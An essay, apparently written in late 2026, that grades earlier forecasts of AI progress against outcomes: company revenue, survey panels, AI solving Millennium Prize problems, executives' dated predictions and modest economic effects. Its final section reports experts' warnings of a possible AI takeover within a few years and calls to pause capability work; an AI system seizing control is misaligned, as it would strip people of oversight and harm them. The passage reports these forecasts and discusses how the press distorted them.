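Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the figure at $105 billion by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Todd's median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion by the end of 2026, the only one of his forecasts that he thinks may be too high.

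### Who was slowest

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that experts' forecasts were better but still too slow. The panel's answers support this more clearly for the public than for the superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts and expected only slightly less progress overall. The superforecasters expected much slower progress on driverless taxis, but faster progress towards the eight-hour horizon and AGI, with a median of 2047 for AGI against the experts' 2050. They also expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the revenue from recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

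Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey in which superforecasters expected AI to beat them on a forecasting test by 2028, an earlier date than the other groups gave. In July 2026, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled people on that test. The forecast is still open because it requires AI to win, but AI now seems likely to do so before 2028.

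Some recent forecasts were accurate a year ahead. Epoch AI reviewed a different group's predictions for the end of 2025 and found a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, close to the actual score of 40.7%. The same group expected 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but the result was 82%. The largest errors concern what happened in 2026.

LEAP asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of AI progress, and the average answer was 23%. This widely reported figure is easy to misread as the probability of rapid progress. If every expert were certain that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid", the average would still be 23%. titotal, the critic of AI 2027's models, pointed out the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report.

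The experts gave a 28% chance to "slow" progress, a scenario in which people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs in 2030. AI progress in mathematics has already gone beyond that scenario.

### The sharpest miss

AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand AI researchers in December 2024. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. In 25 years, people had solved one of them.

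On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that thousands of AI agents worked in parallel for 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. The researchers had expected the first such result to take about thirty years, and it took 21 months.

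In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight rather than more work and money. They were probably right that it needed insight, but it no longer follows that spending more on computing power cannot produce insight.

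In August and September 2025, LEAP had asked about an easier event, AI solving a Millennium problem or substantially helping to solve one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave this a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so neither technical knowledge nor a good forecasting record made much difference. But the experts disagreed widely, and a quarter of them thought the chance by 2030 was at least 50%. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

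This result alone does not prove that the experts were badly calibrated, but their reasons are easier to judge. Many who gave low probabilities argued that language models could not produce the "deep conceptual breakthroughs" required, or that AI would need an entirely new design. They were wrong about what the technology could do. Others relied on the base rate of one solution in 25 years, and so assumed that the people working on the problems would remain the only ones able to solve them.

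A third reason was that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Some panellists thought this made a confirmed solution by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, so they may have expected AI to be more capable than their answers suggest.

Many mathematicians were still unprepared in the summer of 2026. An Understanding AI reporter spoke to more than twenty at a congress in Philadelphia in late July for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. AI had already disproved a central conjecture in geometry, but many were optimistic about their own work, and a fair number seemed to expect AI to keep complementing human talent. But Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, the field's highest honour, was confident that AI would "very shortly" surpass professional mathematicians at their present work, and announced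 that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to many more problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' immediate responses. Tim Santens wrote that one of the results had seemed like "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Like the earlier geometry result, these solutions came partly from applying known ideas in new places.

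Forecasts made after Navier-Stokes were bolder. In September the Russian mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky predicted in a column, reported in RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»* (2026), that most or all of the five remaining Millennium problems would be solved within five to ten years. He joked that if they were all solved by New Year, there would still be time to toast his mistake with champagne. One of the five was solved about two months later, which is compatible with his forecast but a much faster start than it suggested.

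In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago many of his colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved Millennium problems. He is impatient with people who choose a new test each time AI passes the old one. His complaint is fair when they do so to avoid changing their minds, but people can also discover that a test measured less than they thought, as they did with chess. Twenty-five Fields medallists wrote in September that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. The comparison with chess is weak, because mathematics is a much broader test and the models that passed it can also write software and hold conversations, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis still does not show that AI can run a company.

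### What the executives had promised

Murphy and colleagues contrast the panel with the heads of leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of those dates have not arrived, but some executives also made shorter-term forecasts that can already be graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026. It counted four as missed and one as correct, a forecast of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table includes the three misses by executives, along with a forecast by Demis Hassabis that LEAP's panellists often cited.

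| Who | What AI would do | Deadline | What happened | How much too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Write 90% of code | June to September 2025 | It had not done so even at Anthropic by October 2025 | More than a month, and longer for other companies |
| Sam Altman | Join the workforce as agents | End of 2025 | Programmers began to delegate whole projects late that year, but few other workers did | Months or more, depending on what counts |
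| Elon Musk | Be smarter than any human | End of 2025 | It surpasses people in some fields and not in others | At least eleven months |
| Demis Hassabis | Solve Navier-Stokes, with his company's help | About July 2026 | OpenAI's model solved it in September 2026 | About two months |

How accurate Amodei's claim was depends on which companies he meant. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), Redwood Research charitably interpreted it as a claim about his own company, and still thought it was false seven months later. Amodei had also said that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he was right about the direction but too early. As a forecast for every company that writes software, the claim was much further off.

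Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the psychologist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

The ledger gives these forecasters a success rate of one in five, whereas Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Both can be right, because the ledger counts a forecast as missed if the event comes even a few weeks after the deadline, while Todd looks at how late the event was. Todd finds that things the leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. By that measure, the leaders were mostly off by months, while AI researchers were off by 28 years on mathematics.

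Todd's rule of thumb, that events take one to three times as long as executives predict, is less useful for the larger claims. Under this rule, Amodei's January 2025 estimate of two or three years for a "country of geniuses" becomes two to nine years, or 2027 to early 2034. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to such an event. The sample is also small, and both Todd and the ledger's owners chose which claims to look at.

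Executives sometimes qualify their dates. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might fail completely, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Recording only the date would make this look like a firm prediction.

### Test scores and the economy

Hassabis and Schmidt forecast what AI could solve, and were more accurate than Amodei and Altman, whose forecasts were partly about how people would work. The same difference appears in national statistics. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

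US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reported. A quarter of American businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* put the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit at 37%, no higher than before. None of these measures changed as much as FrontierMath scores, which rose from 19% to 94% in about seventeen months.

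AI has had some effect on employment. A November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, mostly because of reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause, but hiring can also fall for other reasons. LEAP's experts had expected a similar slowdown, with white-collar employment growing by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030 instead of the 6.8% implied by the earlier trend. At the largest technology companies, the share of new hires with a year's experience or less fell from 15% in 2023 to about 7% by late 2025.

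AI has also raised economic output through construction. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came from companies buying computers and software, so it does not show that AI had made other businesses more productive.

Todd reports one measure of AI use at work that rose faster than the panel expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But the institute had shown panellists a starting value of 2% for late 2024, which the researchers who estimated it later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the true starting point was 4.1%, use grew by about 40%, less than the doubling panellists had forecast from 2%.

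One explanation for the gap is that organisations change slowly whatever AI can do. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, told the Guardian in January 2026 that people were beginning to realise how much real-world inertia would delay social change, as HotNews.ro reports. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same case in "AI as Normal Technology".

The other explanation is that the effects are still to come. A LEAP panellist compared AI to online shopping. A 1995 prediction that it would exceed 5% of sales by 2000 would have been far too early, but the same figure would have been too low for 2010. Revenue gives this view some support. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $105 billion a year would be only about a third of 1% of American output even if Americans had paid all of it, so it shouldn't be clearly visible in national statistics yet. But it had multiplied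 by 3.5 in about eight months, and two more periods of such growth would take it to about 4% of output.

The two explanations are compatible and differ mainly in what a better model would change. If organisations are the obstacle, AI use should keep rising gradually even after models improve greatly, but if AI has been too unreliable to do whole jobs, use could rise quickly once it can do them. The 2026 figures fit either explanation, because revenue grew very fast while the share of companies reporting higher or lower profits did not grow.

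### November 2026

Several prominent people moved their forecast dates much closer because of developments in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training method behind chatbots and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, began a series of lectures in Toronto on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months".

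A week later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano gave a probability of about one in three that superintelligence would arrive within a year if development continued at its current pace. He reasoned that AI had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, as many as in a very productive decade, and that something similar could happen in AI research. He took METR's estimate as a sign that this had begun. He called for companies to pause some of their work on making AI more capable.

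The step from mathematics to AI research is the weakest part of this argument. A computer can check a proof, and a model can attempt thousands at once, but an experiment in AI research may need scarce chips and take weeks. METR's report is more direct evidence, but its range was wide and most of the data was not public. These doubts are compatible with Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive within the year.

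His forecast changed as other people passed it on. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had been telling audiences that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. After hearing Christiano, he said that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", and he was due to tell European leaders so in Dublin on 13 November. Freedom Bunker's headline called this an "18-Month Warning". Christiano's quoted remarks gave three years for a high risk and six to twelve months for a meaningful one, and they concerned a takeover by AI, which is a different event from AI becoming smarter than people. (Hinton has a missed forecast of his own in AI Forecast Ledger, about AI making radiologists obsolete.)

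Other newspapers and websites varied in how much detail they kept. HeadTopics' Japanese article *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026) put the one-in-three probability in its headline and the condition about the pace of development in the text. Defense One's headline for Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) was that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", with no probability. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* used the nearer end of the researcher Alex Turner's range of a year to 18 months and also gave no probability for the date, although another NDTV headline about Turner gave a one-in-three chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years.

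Headlines like these keep "may" or "could", so they do not present the forecast as certain. But those words fit a 5% chance as well as a 60% chance, so a reader cannot tell which the expert meant. A handful of articles cannot represent the whole press, though these suggest that journalists are more likely to keep a probability when the forecaster states it as one simple number.

In January of that year, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* had also reported that the AI 2027 team had postponed its forecast of superintelligence to 2034. The article explained that 2027 had been only the most likely year. Ten months later, the same team gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. A reader who had learned only the 2034 date would have had little reason to expect such a large reversal.

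On his blog, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as "a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". He thought it would be surprising, though not shocking, if nothing close to an automated AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. He therefore rejected plans that assume more time than 2027 allows and plans with no fallback if the crucial events come later. A government that followed this advice would need safeguards that work within a year, and enough funding to maintain them if those events had not happened by then.
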